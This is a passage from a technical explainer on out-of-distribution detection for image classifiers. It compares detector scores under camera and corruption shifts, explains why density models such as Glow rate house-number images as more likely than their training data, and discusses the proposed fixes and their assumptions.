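|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, resizing and flips | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same plus mild and strong digital changes | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Crops, resizing and flips plus real camera changes | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| All of these | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Digital augmentation added more than six points on digitally corrupted pictures but nothing on pictures that a real camera had degraded. Only training on real camera changes helped with those. To build that training set, Baek and colleagues had to decide how much distortion was too much, and they used a numerical measure of visual similarity to leave out photographs too distorted to identify.

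The choice of model matters as much. A standard ResNet-50 classified 50% of the photographs correctly, averaged over all the manual camera settings in the test set. The largest version of DINOv2, which has about 40 times as many parameters and was trained on many more images, reached 80%. The same set of photographs is therefore OOD for ResNet-50 but not for DINOv2 under Guérin and colleagues' definition with a threshold of 0.75.

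### New classes with the look held constant

If appearance and class both affect a detector's score, an experiment has to vary one while holding the other constant. In most OOD test sets, the images show new classes but also come from different websites, cameras or selection procedures, so a detector could get a good result by picking up those differences. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) introduced a test set that avoids much of this problem. Its new classes come from ImageNet-21K, the parent collection of ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, so both groups share a collection procedure and a dictionary of classes, WordNet, which is a tree in which general terms branch into more specific ones.

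The researchers removed every class whose status was doubtful. They first removed the 1,000 known classes and everything above or below them in the tree, since "frozen dessert", for example, contains ice cream. They also removed every kind of organism, because the tree handles living things inconsistently and doesn't, for instance, place cattle under "herbivore". To deal with cases like the cat and the dog-versus-vehicle classifier, they widened each known class as far as it would go without merging with another known class, and dropped any candidate that fell inside the widened version.

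In the last step, they spent about 20 hours manually picking out 637 classes that people can tell apart from the known ones by eye. This ruled out the viola, which looks too much like a violin, and the aqualung, because nearly every picture of one shows a scuba diver, a known class. A further six-hour review removed mislabelled images and left 31,807. The resulting set isolates semantic shift better than most, but it contains no animals or plants, so a detector's performance on it doesn't show how well it would spot a new species.

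### Detectors react to the look more than to the class

The researchers compared new classes that look like ordinary ImageNet pictures with known classes that look different. The known classes came from ImageNet-R, which contains artworks, cartoons, toys and similar renditions. They divided each set into 100 groups by distance from the nearest ImageNet picture, measured using features from a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. At similar distances, energy, ReAct (which caps unusually large activations before computing energy) and ViM (which combines energy with a measure of how far the features stray from the main directions of variation in ID data) all separated the renditions from ordinary ImageNet pictures better than they separated the new classes. The comparison depends on the network used to measure distance. If that network is less sensitive to drawing style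 than the classifier is, two groups at the same measured distance may not be equally far from ImageNet in the classifier's own features.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also give the example of a picture of an ostrich. A ResNet-50 classifier labelled it correctly with almost 100% confidence, and every detector scored it as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images. When the researchers zoomed in, the classifier still gave the right label with 98% confidence, which was higher than its confidence on 95.3% of the new-class images. But the energy score now ranked the ostrich as more familiar than only 83.7% of them, ViM 61.6% and ReAct 61.4%. One picture proves little about zooming in general, but the drop in scores is a little surprising because ImageNet classifiers usually train on randomly cropped and enlarged pictures.

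Another test ran seven detectors on five untrained ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so no image should be more familiar to it than any other, and every AUROC should be about 0.5. It was about 0.5 for the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. However, the detectors rated severely blurred pictures as unfamiliar, and very noisy ones as *more* familiar than clean ones. The networks had learned nothing, so some of a detector's response to blur or noise must come from the architecture and the formula for the score.

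Contrast shows how that can happen. Take a simplified network that consists only of weighted sums and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and suppose it adds no constants anywhere. If the network receives each pixel as a difference from the picture's average grey, a contrast factor $c > 0$ multiplies every activation by $c$, and every logit too:

$$f(c\,x) = c\,f(x)$$

The logits of 4, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and rabbit become 2, 0.5 and 0 at $c = 0.5$. The prediction is still "dog", but MSP falls from 0.94 to 0.74 and the energy score from 4.07 to 2.31. At $c = 0.1$, MSP is 0.41 and the energy score is 1.28. This is only a rough model of real networks, which add constants and whose predictions eventually change. But it shows that a score can fall steadily with contrast while the order of the classes stays the same. Blur also flattens differences between neighbouring pixels,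 and a similar effect may occur in the untrained networks.

The largest experiment used trained networks and a harder task. The detector had to rank pictures of known classes as more familiar than pictures of new classes, even when the known classes appeared in corrupted photographs, renditions or sketches. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 networks. KNN scores a picture by its distance to nearby training pictures in feature space.

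| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.515 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.378 | 0.307 |
| ReAct | 0.634 | 0.414 | 0.350 | 0.369 |
| KNN | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector usually gets the order wrong. Given a sketch of a known object and a photograph of an unknown one, KNN rates the sketch as more unfamiliar about 74% of the time. MSP, the oldest and simplest score here, handles changes of appearance best, but it does no better than guessing on the renditions and sketches.

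The same study casts doubt on some of the reported progress in detecting new classes. ViM's AUROC was 4.3 points higher than MSP's on OpenImage-O, a test set from another source, but this advantage disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. The advantage may have come from differences in how people collected the images, but the two sets also contain different classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

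### Should a detector flag a dim photograph of a dog?

Whether these results count against the detectors depends on what a detector is for. KNN ranks sketches as strange, and they do look unlike the photographs in the training set. That ranking is useful to someone who wants a warning about unfamiliar appearance, but it is a false alarm for someone who wants a warning about new classes.

One argument for flagging only new classes is that it keeps the system useful. Developers work hard to make classifiers label a dog correctly in dim light, and a detector that rejects every dim picture wastes that work. Guérin and colleagues point out, using images like the brightened cat, that such rejections also make the system unavailable in conditions it could have handled. As models improve, they handle more kinds of change, so a detector that flagged every change would reject more images that the model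 could have labeled correctly.

*Full-spectrum OOD detection* turns this view into a benchmark. It counts both ordinary and altered pictures of known classes as ID, and the detector must separate them from pictures of new classes. This goal is coherent, but current post-hoc scores mostly fall short of it. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports results for about twenty detectors. With ImageNet as the ID data, the energy score's average AUROC over five sets of new classes is 0.84 in the ordinary test and 0.67 in the full-spectrum one, while its FPR@95 rises from 50% to 69%. The best detector on the full-spectrum test, ASH, which removes the smaller activations and rescales the rest, has an average AUROC of 0.76. On the set whose new classes are closest to ImageNet's, the energy score's AUROC is only 0.53.

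It's possible to design a score that is nearly unaffected by contrast. Guglielmo and Masana propose ranked activation shift, which sorts a picture's activations by size and replaces them with a fixed list of values. The largest activation becomes the average largest activation in ID data, the second largest becomes the average second largest, and so on. In the simplified network above, a contrast change rescales all the activations without reordering them, so the score would be the same at every $c > 0$. Real networks don't behave exactly this way, but they show some of the effect. When Guglielmo and Masana applied the method to many layers at once, it strongly improved the classifier's accuracy on low-contrast CIFAR-10 images, but it reduced accuracy under other corruptions, which cancelled the gain on average. Applying it only to the next-to-last layer barely changed accuracy. On the full-spectrum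 ImageNet test, its AUROC was 0.70, somewhat better than energy and below ASH.

The opposing side worries about ignoring contrast because some changes leave too little in the picture to support any label, and a classifier will assign one anyway. In ImageNet-ES, for example, photographs taken at some camera settings lost the visual features that a prediction needs but kept the label of the picture shown on the screen. A full-spectrum benchmark that included such photographs would score a detector as wrong for rejecting them, which is hard to defend when the image is almost solid black.

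Labelling all the photographs in ImageNet-ES as ID, or all of them as OOD, would produce many errors. Baek and colleagues computed three scores for them, and the results were spread from values typical of familiar pictures to values typical of new classes. The researchers therefore tried labels that depend on the model, counting a picture as acceptable if the classifier gets it right. They plotted average score against accuracy for each of 54 combinations of camera setting and lighting. MSP tracked accuracy reasonably well, but ViM did not. Its score rose as accuracy approached zero, so it accepted many of the worst photographs as familiar. Yet ViM was the best of the five detectors at finding new classes in the same study.

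One might hope to draw the line where a person can no longer recognise the object. The same experiments make that look unreliable. Some of the settings that gave the highest accuracy produced pictures so pale that people would struggle to say what was in them, and some photographs from the worst settings were easy for a person to read. The camera's automatic exposure, which aims at pictures that please people, gave ResNet-50 an accuracy of only 32%, compared with 80% at good manual settings and 86% on the original files. (The researchers chose the good settings by looking at accuracy on the test set, so a camera that had to find them by itself would probably do worse. The photographs also show a flat screen, where light behaves differently from the way it does on solid objects.)

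The gap between 32% and 80% also suggests that a system could respond to an alarm about exposure by changing the camera settings and taking the picture again, an option that neither side of the dispute discusses at length. An alarm about a new class, by contrast, calls for rejecting the input. A detector that ignores lighting would miss the chance to retake the picture, even when the classifier happens to be right.

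### A bigger change can be harder to detect

Both sides tend to assume that detection gets easier as images differ more from the training data. In the ImageNet-OOD experiment, this was true on average. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, by Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes a systematic exception in medical and industrial images. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

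In the main experiments, the researchers trained classifiers to label skin lesions in photographs as malignant or benign, using only images free of ink marks, rulers and colour charts. They then tested whether detectors would flag images that contained ink or a chart. These objects don't alter the correct diagnosis, so their presence is a covariate shift. Altogether, the researchers evaluated 40 detectors in 3,795 configurations on seven benchmarks, and sorted 11,355 images by the colour of the object.

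Most detectors did better when the object's colour was similar to the lesion's. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, although black is much further from the colour of a lesion. On the real skin images, feature-based detectors lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC when the colour was dissimilar, while detectors based on the network's output or next-to-last layer lost 1.5. To rule out other explanations, for example that black charts happened to appear in easier photographs, Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts, turning the reddish ones black and giving the others the average colour of a lesion. Most detectors still did worse on the dissimilar colours.

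A second experiment varied only brightness. The classifiers were trained to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, where the heart appears as a bright region. The researchers added a small square, covering 1% of the image, and varied its intensity from dark to bright. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better, and its AUROC fell by about 6% on average when the square went from brightest to darkest. When they retrained the classifiers on copies of the X-rays in which the heart was dark, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones, by about 4%. Only the appearance of the heart, the region that mattered for the task, had changed between the two cases.

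For skin images, the explanation seems to be how feature-based scores weight directions. Differences in ink colour fell mainly along directions in which ID features vary a lot (rank correlation 0.47). The Mahalanobis distance discounts those directions, so a large colour change could add little to the distance. To check this, the researchers used the colour charts to find the five directions most sensitive to colour, removed them from the features, and tested the detectors on ink. The gap between similar and dissimilar colours shrank for several feature-based detectors.

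Colour jitter during training narrowed the gap less reliably. A light version helped KNN but slightly widened the gap for another feature-based detector. A heavy version also lowered diagnostic accuracy by 5.5 points. The poorly detected colours did affect diagnosis, as purple ink reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20 points and black ink by 9. A full-spectrum benchmark would count images with either ink as familiar, since the correct diagnosis is unchanged.

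### Can a score reveal which kind of shift occurred?

If operators knew what caused each alarm, much of the dispute would matter less. They could relight a dim scene, wipe ink off a lens or reject an unknown object. A single score rarely provides that information. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this limit. If different inputs share the same score, then different distributions of inputs can produce exactly the same distribution of scores, and no test based on the score alone can tell those input distributions apart.

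They also measured the problem with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and five kinds of OOD input: butterflies, handwritten digits, pictures with 20% of their pixels blacked out, pictures with small adversarial changes designed to fool the classifier, and mirror images. (Many developers flip training pictures at random, which can make mirror images ID instead.) The energy score separated ID from OOD inputs with an average AUROC of 0.82, but a small network given only that score identified the kind of input correctly just 43% of the time. With the scores of all ten baseline detectors, it was correct 71% of the time, so the detectors respond somewhat differently to different shifts.

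DISC, the method that Jaziri and colleagues propose, adds noise to each picture at several strengths, has a diffusion model (a generative model trained to remove noise) restore it, and records how the result differs from the original in pixels, structure and texture. With ImageNet as the ID data, DISC identified the kind of shift correctly 62% of the time, against 34% for a combination of existing scores. On CIFAR-10 it was no better than the combined scores, at 71%. DISC needs more computation than an ordinary score, and the network that identifies the shift has to be trained on labelled examples of each kind. An operator could supply examples of fog, glare and ink in advance, but the network would have no label for a fault that nobody had anticipated.

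## Why does a model of the data's probability not settle the question?

A network that sorts alarms by cause needs labelled examples of each fault. A density model seems to avoid that requirement because it needs neither class labels nor OOD images. It learns the density $p(x)$ of the training images, and the detector flags any new image with low $p(x)$. The idea goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop on novelty detection.

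Training raises the log-density that the model assigns to the training images. Total probability must stay at 1, so putting more density around those images leaves less for elsewhere. One would therefore expect a model trained on images of animals and vehicles to assign low density to images of house numbers.

For a long time nobody could fit good density models to images, but by 2018 there were several kinds. PixelCNN predicts an image one pixel at a time. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. A *normalizing flow*, such as Glow, is an invertible function $g$ that turns an image into a vector of the same length. Developers train it so that these vectors follow a standard Gaussian with density $p_Z$. The density of an image is then

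$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(g(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial g}{\partial x} \right|$$

The last term, often called the volume term, measures how much $g$ stretches the space around $x$.

### House numbers get a higher density than the training images

The proposal failed a simple test that Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues ran in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow on one dataset, scored images from another, and reported the results in bits per dimension, the average number of bits per stored value that a compression scheme built from the model would need. A lower figure therefore means a higher density.

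| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images is only 1.075 bits per value, but each image has 3,072 values. The total gap is about 3,300 bits per image, so the model assigns a typical SVHN house number a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

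The whole distribution of scores was shifted, so a few odd images didn't cause this. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder behaved the same way. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference, and early stopping couldn't have helped, since the house numbers had the higher density throughout training. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density. Plain images of a single colour got the highest density of all under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

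The researchers' explanation is that pixel values in SVHN vary less. A one-dimensional example shows why lower variance matters. Under N(0,1), the log-density at $x$ is a constant minus $x^2/2$, so its average over a source with mean 0 and variance $v$ is the same constant minus $v/2$. That average is the constant minus 0.5 for the ID data, which has $v = 1$, and the constant minus 0.25 for a more concentrated source with $v = 0.5$. The concentrated source gets the higher average log-density even though N(0,1) is exactly the right model of the ID data.

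Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result for a restricted version of Glow in which the volume term is the same for every image. They approximated the log-density by a quadratic curve around the average image, which is roughly the same in the two datasets. The average log-density of SVHN then exceeds that of CIFAR-10 by about

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

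Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the flow's Gaussian, and each $\alpha$ depends on the trained weights for one colour channel. The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's. Every term is a square times a positive number, so no choice of weights can reverse the order.

If low variance is the cause, shrinking an image's variance should raise its density. The researchers moved pixel values towards the mid-grey value of 128, and the density of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose. The approximation is crude, though, and the derivation doesn't cover the standard Glow. In that model, SVHN's higher density came from the volume term, while the Gaussian term was slightly higher for CIFAR-10.

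*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) later measured the effect at five levels of severity. With a Glow model of CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting reduced contrast was 0.39 at the mildest level and 0.02 at the strongest, so the model gave the lowest-contrast images a higher density than ordinary ones about 98% of the time. Blur gave a similar decline, from 0.44 to 0.05, but added noise gave a perfect 1.00 at every level. A classifier's energy score tends to fall as contrast falls, so it could mark a photo of a dog in fog as unfamiliar when a density model rates the same photo as familiar.

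### A perfect density model would not be enough

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect density model would not settle whether an input is anomalous, though a better model than these might give house numbers a low density. They start from the principle that, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, whether an input is anomalous should not depend on which continuous, invertible description of it the detector receives. A photograph is one of many possible records of a scene, and an invertible change to the record loses no information about the scene. We already expect this consistency of a classifier, which should still recognize a dog in a picture after someone converts the file to another format.

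Density violates the principle. If $z = f(x)$ is an invertible redescription of the data, the *change-of-variables formula* gives the new density:

$$p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|^{-1}$$

Density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. In one dimension, the formula divides the old density by the slope of $f$.

Cameras apply a tone curve when they convert light into stored brightness values, and such a curve can reverse the ranking of photographs by probability density. Suppose we describe each photograph by one number, its brightness $x$ between 0 and 1, with density $2x$, so bright photographs are common and dark ones rare. We can store $x^2$ or $x^4$ instead of $x$.

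| Stored value | Density at that value | Photograph with x = 0.9 | Photograph with x = 0.1 | The 5% with the lowest density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $2x$ | 1.8 | 0.2 | the darkest |
| $x^2$ | $2x / 2x = 1$ | 1 | 1 | undefined, as all are equal |
| $x^4$ | $2x / 4x^3 = 1/(2x^2)$ | 0.62 | 50 | the brightest |

All three detectors have an exact model of the same photographs, yet they rank them differently. The detector that uses $x$ gives the bright photograph nine times the probability density of the dark one, while the detector that uses $x^4$ gives the dark photograph about 80 times the density of the bright one.

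Photographs with $x$ between 0.895 and 0.905 make up 1.8% of the total whether we store $x$ or $x^4$, and those between 0.095 and 0.105 make up 0.2%. Both bands are 0.01 wide in $x$, but in $x^4$ the bright band is 0.029 wide and the dark one only 0.00004. Density is probability divided by width, so the dark band has the higher density in $x^4$.

In the greying test, the researchers altered the pictures and kept the model fixed, which showed how that particular model responds to a change in the input. The tone curve changes how brightness is recorded, and it shows that the ranking depends on that choice. Suppose someone darkens one photograph from 0.1 to 0.01 and scores it with the original model. Its density falls from 0.2 to 0.02 because it is now a darker photograph. If they instead store the square of every photograph's brightness, including those in the training set, and recalculate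 the density, the photograph at 0.1 is stored as 0.01 but has a density of 1. No photograph has been altered, and anyone can recover the old values by taking square roots.

The density of $x^2$ is flat because $x^2$ is the share of photographs darker than $x$, and replacing each value with the share of the data below it produces a uniform distribution. A *Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement* extends this to many dimensions by replacing each coordinate in turn with the share of the data below it among inputs with the same earlier coordinates. If the density is positive throughout a convex region, the result is a cube in which every point has density 1. Each point still represents the same input as before, but no rule based on density can now pick out an anomaly.

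One can also choose the ranking in advance. Let $s(x)$ be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Keep every coordinate except the last, and replace the last one, $x_D$, by

$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p_X(x_1, \dots, x_{D-1}, t)}{s(x_1, \dots, x_{D-1}, t)}\, dt$$

The slope of this map is $p_X/s$, so dividing $p_X$ by the slope gives $s$. Storing $x^4$ is the case $s(x) = 1/(2x^2)$.

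Requiring the redescribed data to follow a standard distribution doesn't prevent this. For any two points in two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that swaps their densities but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The map makes the data uniform, rotates a small region so that the two points change places, and then undoes the first step. The rotation fades to nothing at the region's edge. So even a flow that turned images into a perfect Gaussian wouldn't be guaranteed to put strange images in its low-density parts.

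### Could natural coordinates rescue density?

One objection is that these maps are contrived and the principle is too strict, because pixel values aren't an arbitrary code. Similar values mean similar colours, and neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. A detector that must give the same result under every invertible map can't use either fact. Real classifiers also do better with some representations than with others.

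Le Lan and Dinh accept that representation matters when data is limited, so their principle assumes unlimited data. Under that assumption, a classifier can learn the right answer in any coordinates, because it has enough labelled examples. A density detector has no examples labelled "unfamiliar". More data makes its density more accurate in the coordinates it started with, but its results still depend on those coordinates.

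The objection is still partly right. Coordinates can carry useful information, and a method that states and defends its choice of coordinates doesn't need to satisfy the principle. But the information then comes partly from the coordinates, so we need to know what we assume by choosing them. In Bishop's interpretation, which Le Lan and Dinh cite, ranking inputs by $p(x)$ is the same as ranking them by the ratio of $p(x)$ to a uniform density. Relying on density in pixel coordinates therefore means assuming, in effect, that OOD images are spread evenly over pixel space. Nearly all images drawn that way look like television static. The assumption fits Glow's perfect detection of added noise, but it doesn't fit house numbers or grey photographs, which look nothing like static.

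Even an exact density can mislead when it is computed over ordinary colour values. In one constructed image, nearly all the pixels are near-black, with their three colour values spread evenly over a cube 10 units wide. About one pixel in a thousand is white and one in ten thousand is dark grey, each colour spread over its own cube 1 unit wide. Black pixels are about 1,000 times as common as white ones but are spread over 1,000 times the volume, so both have a density of about 0.001, while dark grey has a density of 0.0001. A density detector would flag the dark grey pixels, which a viewer would hardly notice, and accept the white ones.

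The choice of brightness scale matters even though image files store whole numbers. An exact image then has a probability rather than a density, and relabelling doesn't change probabilities, but the probability still depends on which brightness values someone chose to merge into one stored number. Suppose a file format has 256 equally wide levels. If it stores $x$ from the tone-curve example, the darkest level holds one photograph in 65,536. If it stores $x^4$, every photograph with $x$ below 0.25 falls into the darkest level, which then holds one in 16. Le Lan and Dinh note that text has the same problem, since the probability of a sentence depends on how it is split into tokens.

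### What the proposed repairs assume

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the density model but change the score. Typicality tests, which accept inputs whose log-density is close to the average, address the house-number result most directly. For a batch of $N$ inputs, the test accepts if

$$\left| H + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n) \right| \le \epsilon$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which equals minus the average log-density of ID data. House numbers can now fail because their density is too high.

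This assumes that OOD inputs will be unusual in their log-density in the chosen coordinates, rather than in some other way. Li and colleagues show how arbitrary that is with a standard Gaussian in many dimensions. Its centre is atypical in its distance from the origin, but typical in the average of its coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly all the data. Conversely, in 3,072 dimensions, the point whose coordinates are all 1 lies at the usual distance of about 55, so its log-density is exactly average and the test accepts it. But its coordinates average 1, about 55 standard deviations from the usual value.

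An unfamiliar image can also have the usual log-density by accident, and so pass a typicality test. Greying an image raises its density and adding noise lowers it, so a picture of a house number with the right amount of added noise should pass. The test's result also depends on the choice of coordinates, because density does. In coordinates that make the model's distribution uniform over a cube, every point in the cube has the same density, so the test counts them all as typical.

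Viviers and colleagues use the same word for a different score, the size of the gradient of the log-density with respect to the pixels. On their Glow model, this score detected reduced contrast better than log-density did, with an AUROC that rose with severity from 0.60 to 0.91, but it did worse on noise, with an AUROC below 0.01 at every severity level. They then combined the two scores by measuring how many standard deviations each lies from its ID average, in either direction, and adding the results. Averaged over all 19 corruptions in the benchmark, the combination had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for log-density and 0.42 for the gradient. It can only detect shifts that move at least one of the two scores.

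*Likelihood ratios* divide the density by a second, background density:

$$r(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{BG}}(x)}$$

Storing the data differently divides the model's density and the background density by the same slope, so their ratio stays the same. In the tone-curve example, with a background that is uniform in $x$, the ratios for the bright and dark photographs are 1.8 and 0.2. Storing $x^4$ instead of $x$ changes the background densities to 0.343 and 250, but the ratios are still $0.617/0.343 = 1.8$ and $50/250 = 0.2$.

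The ratio therefore satisfies the principle, but it requires choosing a background model, which is a guess at the OOD term in Bayes' rule. One method described in *OOD Detection with Immature Models* (Montazeran and Köthe, 2025) trains the background model on randomly perturbed inputs, so that it learns general statistics but not the objects. This assumes that the perturbation destroys what makes an input familiar and leaves the rest. Other methods train the background model on a broad collection of images, but according to Montazeran and Köthe, a suitable collection is often unattainable.

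*Complexity correction* is a ratio in disguise. It starts from the observation that simple images get high densities, and uses an ordinary file compressor to measure simplicity. Viviers and colleagues give the score as

$$S(x) = -\log p(x) - L(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is the length of the compressed image, for example as a PNG file, and a high score means unfamiliar. Working in bits, the Glow results come to about 7,340 bits for a typical house number and 10,640 for a typical CIFAR-10 test image. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the compressor needs 8,000 and 12,000 bits. The scores are then −660 and −1,360, and the house number is now the stranger of the two.

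A compressor that needs $L$ bits for an image in effect gives it a probability of $2^{-L}$, so subtracting $L$ amounts to using the compressor as the background model. The correction therefore assumes that these probabilities describe OOD inputs well. That may be reasonable for house numbers, but the correction seems to help much less with damaged pictures of familiar classes. Viviers and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder that uses the correction. It was a leading detector of new classes, but its average AUROC on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was only 0.57.

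The fourth repair starts from the observation that a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a very high density but never generates them. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains this by distinguishing density from probability. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, so a region with a very high density can still have almost no probability if its volume is tiny.

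They illustrate this with two clusters in three dimensions. The ID cluster is spread over a thin sheet, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller $\varepsilon$ in the third. The OOD cluster is a thin thread, with $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two, and the model gives it a tiny share $\delta$ of the total probability. Comparing the densities at the two centres gives

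$$\frac{p(\text{centre of thread})}{p(\text{centre of sheet})} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the density at the centre of the thread is ten times higher, although only one generated point in a thousand comes from the thread.

The *local intrinsic dimension* is the number of directions in which a point can move while staying within the data. It is 2 for the sheet and 1 for the thread. Kamkari and colleagues estimate this number from the trained model and accept an image only if both its density and its local dimension are high. House numbers fail on dimension because they vary in fewer ways than photographs of animals and vehicles. The effect runs in one direction because a model can't give a high density to a source that varies in more ways without also giving it a lot of probability, and the model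 would then generate such images. They report that their method matches or beats the best earlier results from the same kinds of model.

The geometry alone doesn't explain why a model would put so much density on house numbers. The geometric explanation therefore relies on earlier findings that flows concentrate on correlations between nearby pixels, which many kinds of image share. It also assumes that ID and OOD images lie on separate surfaces. If so, the true density on house numbers is close to zero, and the high values are an error of the model. Le Lan and Dinh doubt this assumption, because even slight random noise in the images spreads some density over all of pixel space and makes the two sources overlap. Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so the disagreement is hard to settle by experiment. The dimension test has one advantage over density, since a smooth invertible change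 of coordinates can alter density but not dimension. But the method also uses density, so such a change can still affect its results.

### A better density model can be a worse detector

If model error were the main problem, detection should improve as density models fit the ID data better. Li and colleagues checked this with three kinds of model.

The first was the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score, fitted to a ResNet-50's features of ImageNet pictures. The researchers gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. The AUROC for the new classes in ImageNet-OOD rose steadily, even as the model's fit to held-out ImageNet features got steadily worse. A likely reason is that the fitted covariance magnifies differences in directions where ID features barely vary, and new classes needn't differ in those directions.

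The second test used flows of various sizes, trained on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows that fitted the faces worst were poor detectors. Detection improved with the fit up to a point, then declined. Some ability to model the data clearly helps, so a worse fit doesn't always improve detection.

The third model was a Diffusion Transformer, a much more capable image generator, also trained on ImageNet. The score for each image was the model's training loss, which measures how well the model removes added noise and is an approximate bound on log-density. This score failed badly on Textures but did fairly well on iNaturalist plants. When noise was added to texture images, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on that dataset. This is a sign of a good image model, but it makes the loss useless for detecting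 that close-ups of surfaces are unfamiliar.

Montazeran and Köthe asked whether an operator could stop training early. They trained Glow for 250 epochs (passes through the training set) and compared the final model with earlier versions. Most of their tests used a score based on the gradient of the log-density with respect to each layer's weights, rather than the density itself. This gradient indicates how much the model would have to change to fit a new image, and they compared its size with the sizes usual for ID images. Redescribing the data adds a term to the log-density that doesn't depend on the weights, so for a given model the gradient avoids the tone-curve problem. However, its size depends on the architecture, including how the weights are arranged and scaled.

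The table shows some of their AUROCs for single images, chosen to include both gains and losses. ImageNet32 is ImageNet with its images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

| Glow trained on | OOD images | Partly trained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ImageNet32 | 0.98 (10 epochs) | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.87 (100 epochs) | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 0.59 (100 epochs) | 0.70 |
| ImageNet32 | SVHN | 0.89 (40 epochs) | 1.00 |

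Partly trained models matched or beat fully trained ones in most pairs of datasets, though the gains were often very small. They were clearest when SVHN was the training set. Montazeran and Köthe suggest that the score responds mainly to textures, dominant colours and other low-level features, which a model learns early.

They also tried the plain density score with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and German traffic signs as the OOD data. Its AUROC fell from 0.63 after 50 epochs to 0.55 at the end of training. Stopping early helped a little there, but it didn't help Nalisnick and colleagues with house numbers, which had higher density than the ID images throughout training. The best stopping point also varied with the dataset, from 1 epoch to 150. An operator who has only ID images has no direct way to find it.

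## Can a classifier's confidence or features reveal an unfamiliar input?

An operator who already runs a classifier may prefer post-hoc scores to a separate density model. These scores add little computation because they reuse the features and class probabilities that the classifier already computes for every input. Li and colleagues argue that they measure the wrong thing. MSP measures how strongly the classifier favors one known label over the others, and the Mahalanobis score measures how unusual the features are. Neither is the probability that the input came from another distribution, although either may track it.

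### Dogs among the cats

To show how features can fail, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on the aeroplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. They then gave it pictures of dogs, whose features fell almost entirely among those of the cats. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the ID pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Features that dogs share with cats, such as fur and four legs, are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the training did not reward features that separate cats from dogs.

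A better formula can't recover information that the features lack. To estimate how much is missing, Li and colleagues used four ImageNet classifiers, two of them ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs, which process an image as a sequence of patches). For each OOD test set, they trained an *oracle*, a linear classifier, on features of both ID and OOD images and tested it on held-out images. A real detector can't train on examples of the OOD data it will face. If the oracle's AUROC is 0.90, Li and colleagues count the remaining 0.10 as irreducible error.

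Any score computed from the features gives the same value to two inputs with the same features. Where ID and OOD inputs overlap in feature space, no such score can rank them better than the ratio of their densities does. MSP and energy have the same limit because they use the logits, which the last layer computes from the features. A linear oracle's error is an estimate of this limit and not a strict bound, because a more flexible classifier might separate the same features better. Li and colleagues call it a proxy. Scores that use earlier layers aren't subject to this limit.

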